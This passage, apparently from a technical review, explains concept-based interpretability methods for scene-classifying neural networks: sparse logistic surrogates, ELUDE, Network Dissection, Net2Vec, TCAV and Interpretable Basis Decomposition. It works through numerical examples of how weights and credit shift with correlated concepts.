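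8. Leave room for concepts that don't belong in the scene, since these are the ones that reveal faults.
9. If a model wrote the list or the labels, ask people to check a sample, including images where the model reported nothing.

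## Fitting concept labels to the classifier's predictions

Researchers can explain a scene classifier by ordinary statistical regression once they have a probe dataset and a list of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues use this as the baseline method in *Overlooked Factors*. It produced the contrasting ADE20k and Pascal explanations in the previous section. The method has four steps.

1. Run the classifier on every probe image and record the predicted scene type.
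2. Write the human labels for each image as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry per concept.
3. For each scene type, fit a formula that predicts from this row whether the network output that type.
4. To imitate the network on a new image, compute all the formulas and take the scene type with the highest score.

The true scene labels play no part, even where the network is wrong.

Recording only the predicted label discards the other class scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues do this in *ELUDE* to keep the explanation understandable. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues instead for measuring a surrogate's errors on all the outputs.

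### The formula and the penalty

The formula in step 3 is a logistic regression. For "bedroom" it is

score = b + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_K A_K

P(bedroom) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where each A is 1 if people marked the concept in the image and 0 if they did not, and b is a constant called the intercept. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* interprets the weights through odds, meaning the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. A concept with weight w multiplies the odds of "bedroom" by e^w, provided all the other labels stay the same. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, and a weight of −0.7 roughly halves them.

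The fitting software looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ lossᵢ + λ ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_K| )

The loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gave to the network's prediction. The rest of the objective is the L1 penalty, whose strength is λ. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.1 adds as much to this penalty as raising it from 4.1 to 4.2, so a concept with only a weak connection to the output ends up with a weight of zero. With a penalty on the squared weights, the step from 0 to 0.1 adds very little and the step from 4.1 to 4.2 adds more than eighty times as much, so this penalty shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero.

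The weight of a concept such as "sconce" (a wall lamp) in predicting "bedroom" stays at zero if two numbers differ by no more than λ. The first is the sum of the bedroom probabilities that the surrogate, using only the other concepts, gives to the training images that contain a sconce. The second is the number of those images that the network labelled "bedroom". Suppose λ is 10 and the probabilities for 40 images with sconces add up to 15. If the network labelled 12 of them "bedroom", the difference is 3 and the weight stays at zero. If it labelled only 2, the difference is 13 and "sconce" gets a negative weight.

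A larger λ gives a shorter formula and usually a worse match. For the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best match on the tuning images. For ELUDE they plotted the match against the number of concepts and took the point where the curve levels off. The penalty applies to each scene type separately, so a short formula for "bedroom" and a short one for "kitchen" may share few concepts. (A grouped penalty would drop a concept from all the formulas at once.)

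### Thirty-seven concepts for a bedroom

Ramaswamy and colleagues print a complete formula of this kind for one photograph that the network labelled "bedroom".

| Effect on the score | Concepts and weights |
|---|---|
| Raises it | bed +4.2, sky +1.3, windowpane +0.8, blind +0.7, fan +0.7, box +0.5, cushion +0.4, bottle +0.4, chest of drawers +0.3, clock +0.3, pot +0.3, ceiling +0.2, carpet +0.2, book +0.2 |
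| Lowers it | coffee table −1.5, sofa −1.3, drinking glass −1.0, television −0.9, sconce −0.9, chair −0.8, armchair −0.6, sink −0.6, switch −0.6, plate −0.5, ottoman −0.5, paper −0.5, tray −0.4, bowl −0.4, bag −0.4, curtain −0.3, chandelier −0.3, table −0.3, wall −0.3, telephone −0.2, fireplace −0.2, spotlight −0.1, flower −0.1 |

Consider a photograph with a bed, a windowpane, a curtain, a chair, a wall and a ceiling. Leaving out the intercept, which the published formula omits, its score is

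4.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.8

The same photograph without the bed scores −0.4. The bed therefore multiplies the odds of "bedroom" by e^4.2, or about 67. The effect on the probability depends on the intercept. With an invented intercept of −3, removing the bed lowers the probability from 69% to 3%. These figures describe the surrogate, not the network.

The other 31 concepts contribute nothing to the sum because they are not in the picture. Their absence still affects the score, since a coffee table would have lowered it from 3.8 to 2.3. An explanation that lists only visible concepts leaves out this effect.

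"Pillow" is not among the 37 concepts, even though "bed" and "pillow" are Ramaswamy and colleagues' own example of a bedroom explanation in *UFO*.

### Negative weights

Twenty-three of the 37 weights are negative, so the formula for "bedroom" consists mostly of signs of other rooms. In the formula, a coffee table multiplies the odds of "bedroom" by e^−1.5, or 0.22, presumably because the network tends to label photographs with coffee tables "living room". This weight doesn't mean that the network contains anything that detects coffee tables and lowers the bedroom score.

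Each weight also depends on which other concepts are in the formula, because it measures what a concept adds when every other label stays the same. Sky can therefore have a weight of +1.3 here, even though it is a strong sign of an outdoor scene. Indoors, sky is visible only through a window, and perhaps the bedrooms in the probe dataset have a window with a view more often than the kitchens and living rooms do.

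The −0.3 for "wall" is also odd, since nearly every bedroom has walls. The software may be partly responsible. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a solver called liblinear, which penalises the intercept along with the other weights, according to the scikit-learn documentation page *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*. Most photographs are not bedrooms, so the fit needs a strongly negative intercept, which the penalty discourages. A small negative weight on a very common concept can partly substitute for it, because it lowers the score of most images. Treder, Mayor-Torres and Teufel (2020), in *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context*, found walls in 11,559 of the 19,290 ADE20k images they used.

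A negative weight can even go to a concept with no connection to the output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes suppressor variables, which carry no information about the outcome but help to correct a variable that does. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will use age to adjust the reading, and age gets a weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal version. Let s be the signal and d an unrelated disturbance, and suppose that the model has access only to

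x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Then x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two variables look equally important, although x₂ contains only the disturbance. In photographs, lighting or weather could be the disturbance.

### When two concepts nearly always occur together

If "bed" and "lamp" label exactly the same images, the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. When two concepts almost always coincide, the division depends on the very few images that have one label but not the other.

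Suppose that 102 of 1,000 probe images contain a bed, 100 of those 102 also contain a pillow, and no pillow appears without a bed. The network assigns the label "bedroom" to 90 of the 100 images that contain both objects and to none of the 898 images without a bed. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fit a plain weighted sum, with no penalty, to the share of images labelled "bedroom". The fitted weights depend on how the network labels the two images that show a bed but no pillow.

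| The network labels these two photographs | Weight of bed | Weight of pillow |
|---|---|---|
| both "bedroom" | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| one "bedroom" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| neither "bedroom" | 0 | 0.9 |

All three surrogates give identical scores to the other 998 images, but one attributes the "bedroom" score entirely to the bed and counts pillows slightly against it, while another attributes the score entirely to the pillow.

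*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general problem. For two concepts with correlation r, measured on a common scale, its analysis implies that the variance of the sum of their weights from one sample to the next is proportional to 1/(1 + r), and the variance of the difference to 1/(1 − r). In the example r is 0.989, so the variance of the difference is about 180 times that of the sum. The data therefore determine the combined weight of "bed" and "pillow" well, but give almost no information about how to divide it between them.

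Sharma and colleagues say weights should be interpreted only if they hardly change between datasets drawn from the same source and if similar features get similar weights. The bedroom formula does poorly on the second condition. A blind adds 0.7 but a curtain subtracts 0.3, and a bottle adds 0.4 but a drinking glass subtracts 1.0. There may be real reasons for these differences, but the formula's good match with the network is not evidence that there are, because such reversals also occur in formulas that predict new data well.

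The L1 penalty shortens the formula but doesn't make the choice of concepts more reliable. For two correlated concepts, weights of 0.9 and 0 incur the same penalty as 0.45 and 0.45, so whichever concept fits the sample slightly better can get all the weight. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) treats this as a general rule, in which an L1 fit keeps one feature from each correlated group and any member can be the one it keeps. This plausibly explains why the bedroom formula has a bed and no pillow. But real fits don't always follow the rule, and this one keeps sofa, armchair, ottoman and coffee table together.

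A penalty on squared weights favours splitting a weight evenly between two concepts, since 0.45² + 0.45² is half of 0.9². This makes the weights more stable, but the list of concepts is no longer short. Sharma and colleagues add that the pattern of weights can still change with the strength of such a penalty, even when the predictions hardly change.

More photographs do not always help either. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) note in *A Stable Lasso* that an L1 fit may be unable to separate an irrelevant variable from relevant ones that are closely correlated with it, however much data is available. A common precaution is to repeat the fit on random subsamples and keep the variables selected most often, but the selections can be divided among correlated variables. If half the runs select "bed" and the other half "pillow", both look unreliable, although every run selected one of them. Anyone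 who repeats an explanation on random halves of a probe dataset should therefore count such pairs together. Nouraie and colleagues propose first ranking the variables by a method that accounts for correlation, then multiplying each variable's penalty by 1 − 1/rank, which removes the penalty on the top-ranked variable.

*Overlooked Factors* contains two different bedroom formulas. Cup, tapestry and lamp are among the leading ADE20k concepts in its comparison of probe datasets, but none of them appears in the 37-concept formula. The two fits probably differ in penalty strength or concept list, and a reader who saw only one could not tell how much the formula depended on that choice.

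### ELUDE: named concepts first, unnamed features for the rest

Better weights cannot make up for missing words. ELUDE, short for Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled Decomposition, fits the named concepts as far as they go and then adds a small number of unnamed features taken from the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the two parts in sequence:

Step 1: choose W to minimise Σᵢ CE( ŷᵢ, WᵀA(xᵢ) ) + λ‖W‖₁

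Step 2: keep W fixed, and choose U and V to minimise Σᵢ CE( ŷᵢ, WᵀA(xᵢ) + VᵀU f(xᵢ) )

Here ŷᵢ is the network's predicted label for image xᵢ, A(xᵢ) is the row of concept labels, and f(xᵢ) is the vector of 512 features. W holds the concept weights for every scene type, and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the surrogate gives to the network's label. U condenses the 512 features into r new numbers, each a weighted sum of all 512. V gives every scene type a weight for each of these r numbers.

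The order of the steps matters because a joint fit could leave the concepts unused. The network's final layer computes its predictions from the 512 features, so a joint fit could reproduce that layer and set every concept weight to zero. Even in step 2, an unrestricted fit could reproduce the final layer. Keeping r small prevents this and leaves a person with perhaps eight unnamed quantities to investigate instead of 512.

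To choose r, Ramaswamy and colleagues find how many unnamed features reproduce the predictions without any concepts, then subtract the number of concepts in use. For a classifier with 16 scene groups, this gave 32 − 29 = 3. The rule is doubtful because any weighted sum with 16 outputs can be written with at most 16 such features, so the figure of 32 probably reflects how the training went rather than how many features are necessary. The match also kept improving well beyond three features, and the researchers settled on eight.

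They then try to name the new features from the images with the highest and lowest values. No theme emerges with only one or two features, but with eight, some correspond to shop windows or golf courses. The individual features are not unique, because one can mix the r features with each other and adjust V to compensate without changing any prediction. A second training run might therefore produce different themes.

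The unnamed part can also include information that the named concepts cover. The L1 penalty shrinks the weight of "bed", and step 2 can restore the difference with features that respond to beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared heatmaps with the outlines of the labelled objects. The average overlap was 8.8% for the original network and 6.5% for the unnamed part, with a lower overlap for the unnamed part on 21 of 29 objects. The drop is modest, so the unnamed part probably still draws on objects that have names.

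### From two classes to 365

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a ResNet18 trained on Places365 at three levels of detail, with ADE20k as the probe dataset. At the coarsest level, the network only has to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, and six of the 112 available concepts reproduce 95.7% of its predictions, against a best attainable match of 97.7%. Positive weights point to an outdoor scene:

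sky +2.14, tree +1.44, building +0.87, ceiling −0.61, wall −1.32, floor −1.59

A patio with sky, a tree, a floor and a wall scores 0.67, which is just on the outdoor side if the intercept is left out. A sunroom with sky, a floor, a wall and a ceiling scores −1.38. This explanation is short, accurate and easy to check by eye, and it needs no unnamed features.

With 16 scene groups, the surrogate uses 29 concepts and reproduces only 46.2% of the network's predictions, while the best attainable is 78.0%. Agreement varies widely between groups. For eight groups, the table gives the true positive rate, which is the share of images the network puts in a group that the surrogate also puts there. The listed concepts can count for or against the group.

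| Scene group | Most important concepts | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | bed, sky, sink, person, tree | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings and towns | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk | 93.5% |
| Water, ice and snow | wall, building, floor, mountain, road | 60.6% |
| Forest, field and jungle | wall, floor, building, tree, road | 40.2% |
| Workplace | sky, tree, bed, building | 14.2% |
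| Shopping and dining | sky, shelf, person, tree, windowpane | 12.4% |
| Indoor sports and leisure | sky | 0% |
| Mountains, desert and sky | wall, mountain, building | 0% |

Three more groups have rates between 3% and 7%, and another five have a rate of zero, bringing the number of groups that the surrogate never correctly reproduces to seven. The formula for "workplace" includes neither a desk nor a computer, and apparently defines a workplace as an indoor scene without a bed.

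Unnamed features close most of the gap, with four raising the match above 70% and eight raising it above 75%. They also seem to capture something general about the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 365-class network into separate classifiers, one for each group, and found that features learned for the 16 groups helped explain these finer classifiers much better than random combinations of the 512 features.

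For all 365 scene types, they used the longer list of 660 concepts. Of the 121 types that the network predicts more than 25 times on ADE20k, the concepts alone never reproduced 46, including "berth" and "arcade". Only eight had a true positive rate above 80%: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. They needed 32 unnamed features to bring the match above 65%, and 64 to bring it above 70%.

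The ELUDE paper also compares its method's leading concepts with those of Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which works inside the network and allows only positive weights. It describes the important positive concepts as largely the same. But for the six randomly chosen scene types, the two methods' top-six lists share only 8 of 36 entries. Both lists include "silver screen" for a cinema and "grille door" for a jail cell, but they have no concepts in common for an embassy. The lists differ partly because ELUDE's include concepts that lower the score, such as sky for a jail cell.

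### Too few words or too few photographs?

Named concepts are enough to separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but they do much worse on finer distinctions, partly because the labels only mark which objects are present. If a bedroom and a hotel room have the same objects marked, any formula that uses only these labels will give them the same scores. Zhou and colleagues count an average of 10.5 kinds of object in an ADE20k image. About ten labels are enough to detect an outdoor scene, but they leave out the size of the bed, the arrangement of the furniture and the style of the room.

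The probe dataset, ADE20k, is also very uneven. The version that Treder and colleagues used has 22,210 images and 872 scene labels, an average of about 25 images per label. It includes 2,241 streets, while some of the scene types they kept have as few as five images. ADE20k's training images alone include 1,389 bedrooms, according to *Halluci-Net* (2020), a paper on generating scenes from partial layouts. Streets and bedrooms are both among the eight scene types that the concepts reproduce well. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention the imbalance as one possible reason for the differences between groups.

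When some scenes are much rarer than others, the surrogate can ignore a concept that helps tell them apart. Suppose that the network labels 900 probe images "home" and 100 "workplace", and that desks appear in 20% of the homes and 80% of the workplaces. Of the images with a desk, 180 are homes and 80 are workplaces, so the surrogate's best guess is "home" even when there is a desk. It matches 90% of the network's predictions but never predicts "workplace". Scikit-learn has an option that weights classes in inverse proportion to their frequency. With this option, the surrogate predicts "workplace" when there is a desk, and the true positive rate for workplaces rises from zero to 80%. But the overall match falls from 90% to 80%, because the surrogate now mislabels the 180 homes with desks. A surrogate can therefore get a higher overall match by ignoring rare scenes. The published description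 of ELUDE's settings does not mention this kind of reweighting.

The penalty makes this worse. For the 16 groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues set the program's parameter C, the inverse of the penalty strength λ, to 0.01, so λ is 100. By the condition given earlier, a concept gets a weight only if the network's count and the surrogate's expected count differ by more than 100 training images. In a small group, the difference can seldom be that large. The seven groups with a rate of zero have at most three concepts each, and "indoor sports and leisure" has only "sky", which lowers the group's score. A longer concept list would not have solved this. "Mountain" was on the list and has a weight in the formula for "mountains, desert and sky", but the surrogate reproduced none of the network's predictions for that group.

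*Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) analysed 3,499 photographs of 16 scene types, with at least 94 of each. A linear classifier that used only the list of objects in each picture performed about as well as people, and it needed only the 64 most informative objects to reach its best performance. Greene's task was easier in some ways, because the scene types were specific, such as "bathroom" and "coast", rather than mixed groups such as "indoor cultural", and because the classifier predicted the true scene type rather than a network's output, errors included. The classifier made markedly different mistakes from people, so even a good classifier built on objects may imitate another observer poorly.

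The gain from ELUDE's unnamed features suggests that the match is also low because the named concepts leave out information. Eight unnamed features raised the match from 46.2% to over 75% on the same unbalanced photographs, so imbalance alone cannot explain the low figure. But some of the gain may come from the fitting method, because step 2 has no L1 penalty and trains all the scene groups together, whereas liblinear fits each group separately. Refitting the 112 concepts the same way as the unnamed features, on a sample with equal numbers from each group, would give a fairer estimate of how much of the network's behaviour the named concepts can reproduce.

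## Finding concepts inside the network

Fitting a formula to concept labels requires nothing from the network except its outputs. Four methods from 2017 and 2018 instead look for concepts among the features that the network computes on the way to those outputs. Network Dissection gives single units names such as "bed". Net2Vec finds combinations of units that together detect a bed, and TCAV measures whether a small step in the direction of "bed" would raise the bedroom score. Interpretable Basis Decomposition divides the score of one photograph among named concepts, so it comes closest to answering why that photograph got its label. (In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues express all four as versions of a single objective.)

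### Names for single units

A unit in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 produces a 7 × 7 map of responses for each photograph. *Network Dissection* uses these maps to name the unit in five steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's responses at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels where the response is above the threshold.
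4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that people outlined, summed over the images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels, people outlined 30,000 pixels of bed, and 5,500 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 5,500 / 34,500, or 0.16, even though more than half of the pixels the unit marks are on beds. Real scores are in this range. In a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the unit that best matches "bed" scores 0.15.

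The 0.5% rule keeps scores low. If a unit's marks cover 0.5% of the pixels and all of them fall on sky, but sky covers 10% of the pixels, the score is only 0.05. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even a perfect detector for it would score below 0.04 and get no name. A wall detector might therefore go unnamed because walls are large.

The problem with a looser threshold is that it matches more units with colours, textures and other general concepts, as Zhou and colleagues describe in their longer paper on the method. They show one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses, and the best name for both is "brown" when the threshold is loose.

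People mostly accept the automatic names. Raters looked at the image regions that most strongly activated each unit in AlexNet, an older and smaller network, and judged 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer to be interpretable. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by other people. In the first layer, where units respond to colours and simple textures, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones.

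A network could store "bed" in a mixture of all 256 features, rather than in a single unit, and work just as well. *Network Dissection* tests whether single units match concepts more often than such mixtures do. It rotates the feature space, which makes each new feature a random mixture of the old ones without losing information. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers on the rotated features and got an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without rotation. Units therefore line up with concepts much more often than random directions do, but the network doesn't need this alignment to classify scenes.

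#### From a unit's name to a prediction

To find out whether a named unit affects the "bedroom" score, one needs the final layer's weights. Zhou and colleagues multiply each unit's response to a photograph by its weight for the predicted class and list the units with the largest products. They demonstrate this on a classifier of human activities built on features from a Places365 network. For one photograph labelled "gardening", the leading units were named person, arm, plate and potted plant. The classifier mislabelled another gardening photograph as "cutting vegetables", and one of the leading units was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

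Such an explanation depends on accurate names for the units, but several names can fit a unit almost equally well. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored the ResNet18's "bed" unit by normalised average precision instead of overlap. The unit scored 96.9% for "bed", 96.8% for "pillow" and 96.0% for "eiderdown" (a kind of quilt), so an explanation could just as well call it "pillow".

Units also respond to images that don't contain the named concept. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures how often this happens in a scene classifier trained on ADE20k. A unit named "buffet" responded to 83.6% of web photographs of buffets and to 32.7% of photographs without one. Counting only responses above 20% of the unit's maximum reduced the false alarms to 12.4%. (On ADE20k photographs, the rate at this threshold was 25.8%.)

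The paper infers that if the unit responds this strongly, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of photographs without a buffet that trigger a strong response, which is different from the share of strong responses that are wrong. If one photograph in 100 shows a buffet, the other 99 produce about 12 false alarms, while the buffet produces at most one correct response. At least 92% of the strong responses then come from photographs without a buffet. A user who reads the names of active units will often see names of concepts that are not in the picture.

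### Names from outside the list

Network Dissection can only use words from Broden. Recent work removes this limit by letting language models propose the names. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to several networks, including a ResNet18 and a ResNet50 trained on Places365. For each unit, the program starts with five high-scoring ImageNet class names and five chosen at random. It then repeats the following steps ten times.

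1. A language model reads the names tried so far, with their scores, and proposes a new one.
2. An image generator makes five pictures of it.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the unit's average response becomes the new name's score.

At the end, the language model proposes a broader term covering the three best names, and the program scores that term too. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended at "weightlifting". On average across the networks, about a quarter of the winning names came from the language model rather than the starting list.

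To compare methods, the researchers generated pictures of the name each method chose for a unit and checked how often they activated the unit more than ordinary control pictures. For the ResNet18 trained on Places365, LINE's pictures did so 93% of the time, against 89% for CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from a fixed vocabulary. The test somewhat favours LINE, which searches with the same image generator that makes the test pictures. With a different generator, LINE's scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods.

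Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore ran a second test without generated pictures. They correlated each unit's response to every image in a dataset with a separate model's rating of how well the image fit the unit's name. The average correlation was 0.05 for the ResNet18 trained on Places365 and 0.04 for the ResNet50. An earlier method, Describe-and-Dissect, reached about 0.06 on both. Some of this weakness is unavoidable because most concepts are absent from nearly all images and the ratings are noisy. But even when a name fits the images that a unit responds to most strongly, it evidently predicts little about the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

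The researchers also edited photographs to remove the named object. When they removed the volcano or the steam train, the responses of two ResNet50 units fell almost to zero. This is better evidence than overlap with outlines, although the editing program sometimes left the object in place or damaged the rest of the picture. The test measured only the units' responses, so it doesn't show that the volcano affected the predicted scene type.

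Open-ended naming helps with units that Broden has no word for, but it helps less with units that respond to several unrelated things, because the search may pursue only one of them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether contrasting example images lead to better names for single units and for directions found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite feature vectors using a few directions at a time. The paper's experiments use photographs of everyday objects and skin lesions, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to scene classifiers.

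### Combinations of units

Requiring several units to respond together can reduce false alarms. In the scene classifier studied in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, three units were named "skyscraper", and each responded to between 52% and 70% of photographs without a skyscraper. All three responded together to only 29% of these photographs, but to 95% of photographs with a skyscraper.

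Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, generalise this by giving every unit in a layer a weight for each concept. As in Network Dissection, they first mark where each unit's response is in its top 0.5%. They then train the weights so that the following sum is positive on the concept's pixels and negative elsewhere:

w₁ × (unit 1 marked here) + w₂ × (unit 2 marked here) + …

A second version detects whether the concept is anywhere in the image, using each unit's average response instead of the marks. In both versions, the list of weights is a concept vector. A vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere corresponds to one unit, so the researchers could compare combinations directly with the best single unit.

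Most of this work used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In its last convolutional layer, the combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts at outlining and 88.1% at detection. Most of the exceptions look like overfitting, since 103 of the 133 concepts that a single unit detected better had no more than 20 training images. For scenes, about 15 of the 256 units were enough for nearly the best detection, while most other kinds of concept needed up to 50. Individual units also helped represent several concepts, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

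Since every concept now has a vector in the same space, one can also ask which concepts are close together. By cosine, the nearest neighbours of "bedroom" were:

headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84, footboard 0.82, shade 0.74

The similarity between "bedroom" and "headboard" doesn't explain a bedroom classification, because the AlexNet had learned to recognise objects and had no bedroom score. The cosines compare detectors that the researchers trained afterwards, and the detectors for "bedroom" and "headboard" will be similar whenever the two labels occur in the same photographs. The nearest concepts also depend on the detectors' task. For "dog", they were cat and horse when the task was outlining, but muzzle and paw when it was detection, presumably because muzzles and paws appear in the same pictures as dogs.

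### Sensitivity to a concept

Connecting a concept vector to a prediction requires knowing what the rest of the network does with the vector's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for this purpose in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

1. Collect images that show the concept (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random images.
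2. Choose a layer and train a linear classifier on its features to tell the two sets apart. The direction that separates them, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v.
3. For each image of the class under study, compute how fast the class score h rises as the features f(x) move along v: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v
4. Report the share of these images for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.
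5. Repeat with new random images, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Using this method, Kim and colleagues found that stripes matter for "zebra" and the colour red matters for "fire engine".

The score says less than it seems to when the chosen layer is the last one before the class scores. There, the class score is a plain weighted sum, so its gradient is the list of final-layer weights for that class, called the class vector. This vector is the same for every image, and so is S. Suppose there are only three features, and

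bedroom = (3, 2, 2), bed = (1, 0, 0), pillow = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The sensitivity to "bed" is 3 × 1 = 3, and the sensitivity to "pillow" is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Both are positive for every image, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.0. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 would also get 1.0. Scores between 0 and 1 can occur in earlier layers, where the gradient differs from image to image, but they still depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead.

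Sensitivity also measures the effect of a hypothetical change, not what the photograph contains. A picture of an empty room has the same sensitivity of 3 to "bed" as a picture of a bed. TCAV can therefore suggest that beds matter to the class "bedroom", but it can't attribute any part of one photograph's score to a bed.

The vectors for "bed" and "pillow" in this example have a cosine of 0.6, so a step towards one is partly a step towards the other. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often overlap in this way. They suggest training a vector to separate one concept from the other. This shows which of the two the class is more strongly associated with, but not how to divide a score between them.

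### Splitting a score into concepts

Interpretable Basis Decomposition does divide the score. Zhou and colleagues start by training a detector for each of 660 Broden concepts on the last convolutional maps. The detector receives the features at one position of the map and predicts whether the concept is there. Because most positions show no bed, they use 20 negative examples for each positive one and retrain five times on the negatives that the detector gets wrong. They then subtract the mean from the weights and scale them to length 1, which gives the concept vector q. On a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the detectors had a mean average precision of 78%. (The median learnability of 7.6% given earlier comes from a much harsher measure.)

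The next step is to write the class vector w as a sum of concept vectors plus a residual vector r:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r, with every weight s above zero

The procedure chooses concepts greedily. At each step, it tries each concept that is not yet in the sum, refits all the weights to make r as short as possible, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest r.

With the three-feature example, "pillow" comes in first. On its own it gets a weight of 3.4 and leaves a residual of length 2.33, while "bed" on its own would leave 2.83. When "bed" joins, the weights become 1.5 for bed and 2.5 for pillow:

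1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3, 2, 2)

No combination of these two concepts can reduce the residual (0, 0, 2) any further, because neither vector uses the third feature.

Multiplying each part by a photograph's features gives that part's contribution to the photograph's score. A photograph with features (2, 1, 1) has a bedroom score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 10, leaving out the constant. The bed contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3, the pillow contributes 2.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 5, and the residual contributes 2 × 1 = 2.

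The heatmap splits in the same way, because the image's features are averages over positions. Suppose the map for the same image has only two positions, with features (4, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0). These average to the image's features, (2, 1, 1).

| | Left position | Right position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Pillow | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Residual | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole heatmap | 16 | 4 | 10 |

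An ordinary heatmap would show only the bottom row. The split shows that the right half of the picture counts entirely because of "pillow".

Networks with several layers after the maps, such as VGG-16, have no fixed class vector. For these, Zhou and colleagues decompose the gradient of the class score, so each photograph has its own weights.

For one photograph of a topiary garden, the largest contributions were 21.0% for "hedge", 7.6% for "palm" and 6.6% for "tail", while "sheep" contributed 4.5%. Topiary is often cut into animal shapes, which may explain the animal words. Two networks misclassified a photograph of a recreation room where playing cards covered a table. ResNet18 labelled it "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG-16 labelled it "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". A developer can learn more from these concepts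 than from two heatmaps that both highlight the table. On average, raters also found such explanations more reasonable than heatmaps.

#### Credit depends on the list

The contributions in the example always add up to 10, whichever concepts are available. What each concept gets can vary a great deal.

| Concept list | Bed | Pillow | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and pillow | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Pillow only | not listed | 6.8 | 3.2 |
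| Bed only | 6 | not listed | 4 |

Without "bed" on the list, the pillow's contribution rises from 5 to 6.8, although the network and the photograph are the same. Adding "bed" back gives it 3 points, 1.8 from the pillow and 1.2 from the residual. This happens because the two vectors overlap. If they were perpendicular, adding one would not change the other's contribution.

Real lists have the same problem on a larger scale because they contain many overlapping concepts, such as bed, headboard, pillow and eiderdown. The vectors also change with the probe dataset, as the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal showed. "Pillow, 50%" therefore means that the pillow vector accounts for half of the score when the score is split among this particular set of vectors.

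The contributions always add up to the whole score, because the residual absorbs whatever the concepts leave over. Zhou and colleagues call the decomposition faithful because it accounts for the whole score, which is true in the narrow sense that the final layer computes this sum. But the total would be just as exact if someone shuffled the names of the concept vectors, so it is not evidence that the vector called "pillow" responds to pillows, or that removing the pillows would lower the photograph's score by 5 points.

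#### How large is the residual?

For a ResNet50 classifying scenes with 660 concepts, the mean residual was 65.9%, so the named concepts accounted for only about a third on average. The paper's illustrated examples have smaller residuals, 40.2% for the living room and 46.0% for the topiary garden, so they probably make the method look better than it typically is.

In a footnote to *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues say that Interpretable Basis Decomposition can explain 65.9% of the network, but that is the share it leaves unexplained. The explained share is 34.1%. They cite the figure to make ELUDE's best attainable match of 78.0% look less low, but even the corrected figure can't be compared with ELUDE's because the two measure different things.

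Zhou and colleagues don't define the percentage precisely, and the result depends on the definition. In the three-feature example, the residual contributes 2 of the 10 points, or 20% of the score. But its length is 2 and the length of the class vector is √17, or 4.12, so by length the residual is 49%. The percentages for single photographs are shares of the score, but they describe the mean as a measure of the residual's magnitude, which could refer to either score or length.

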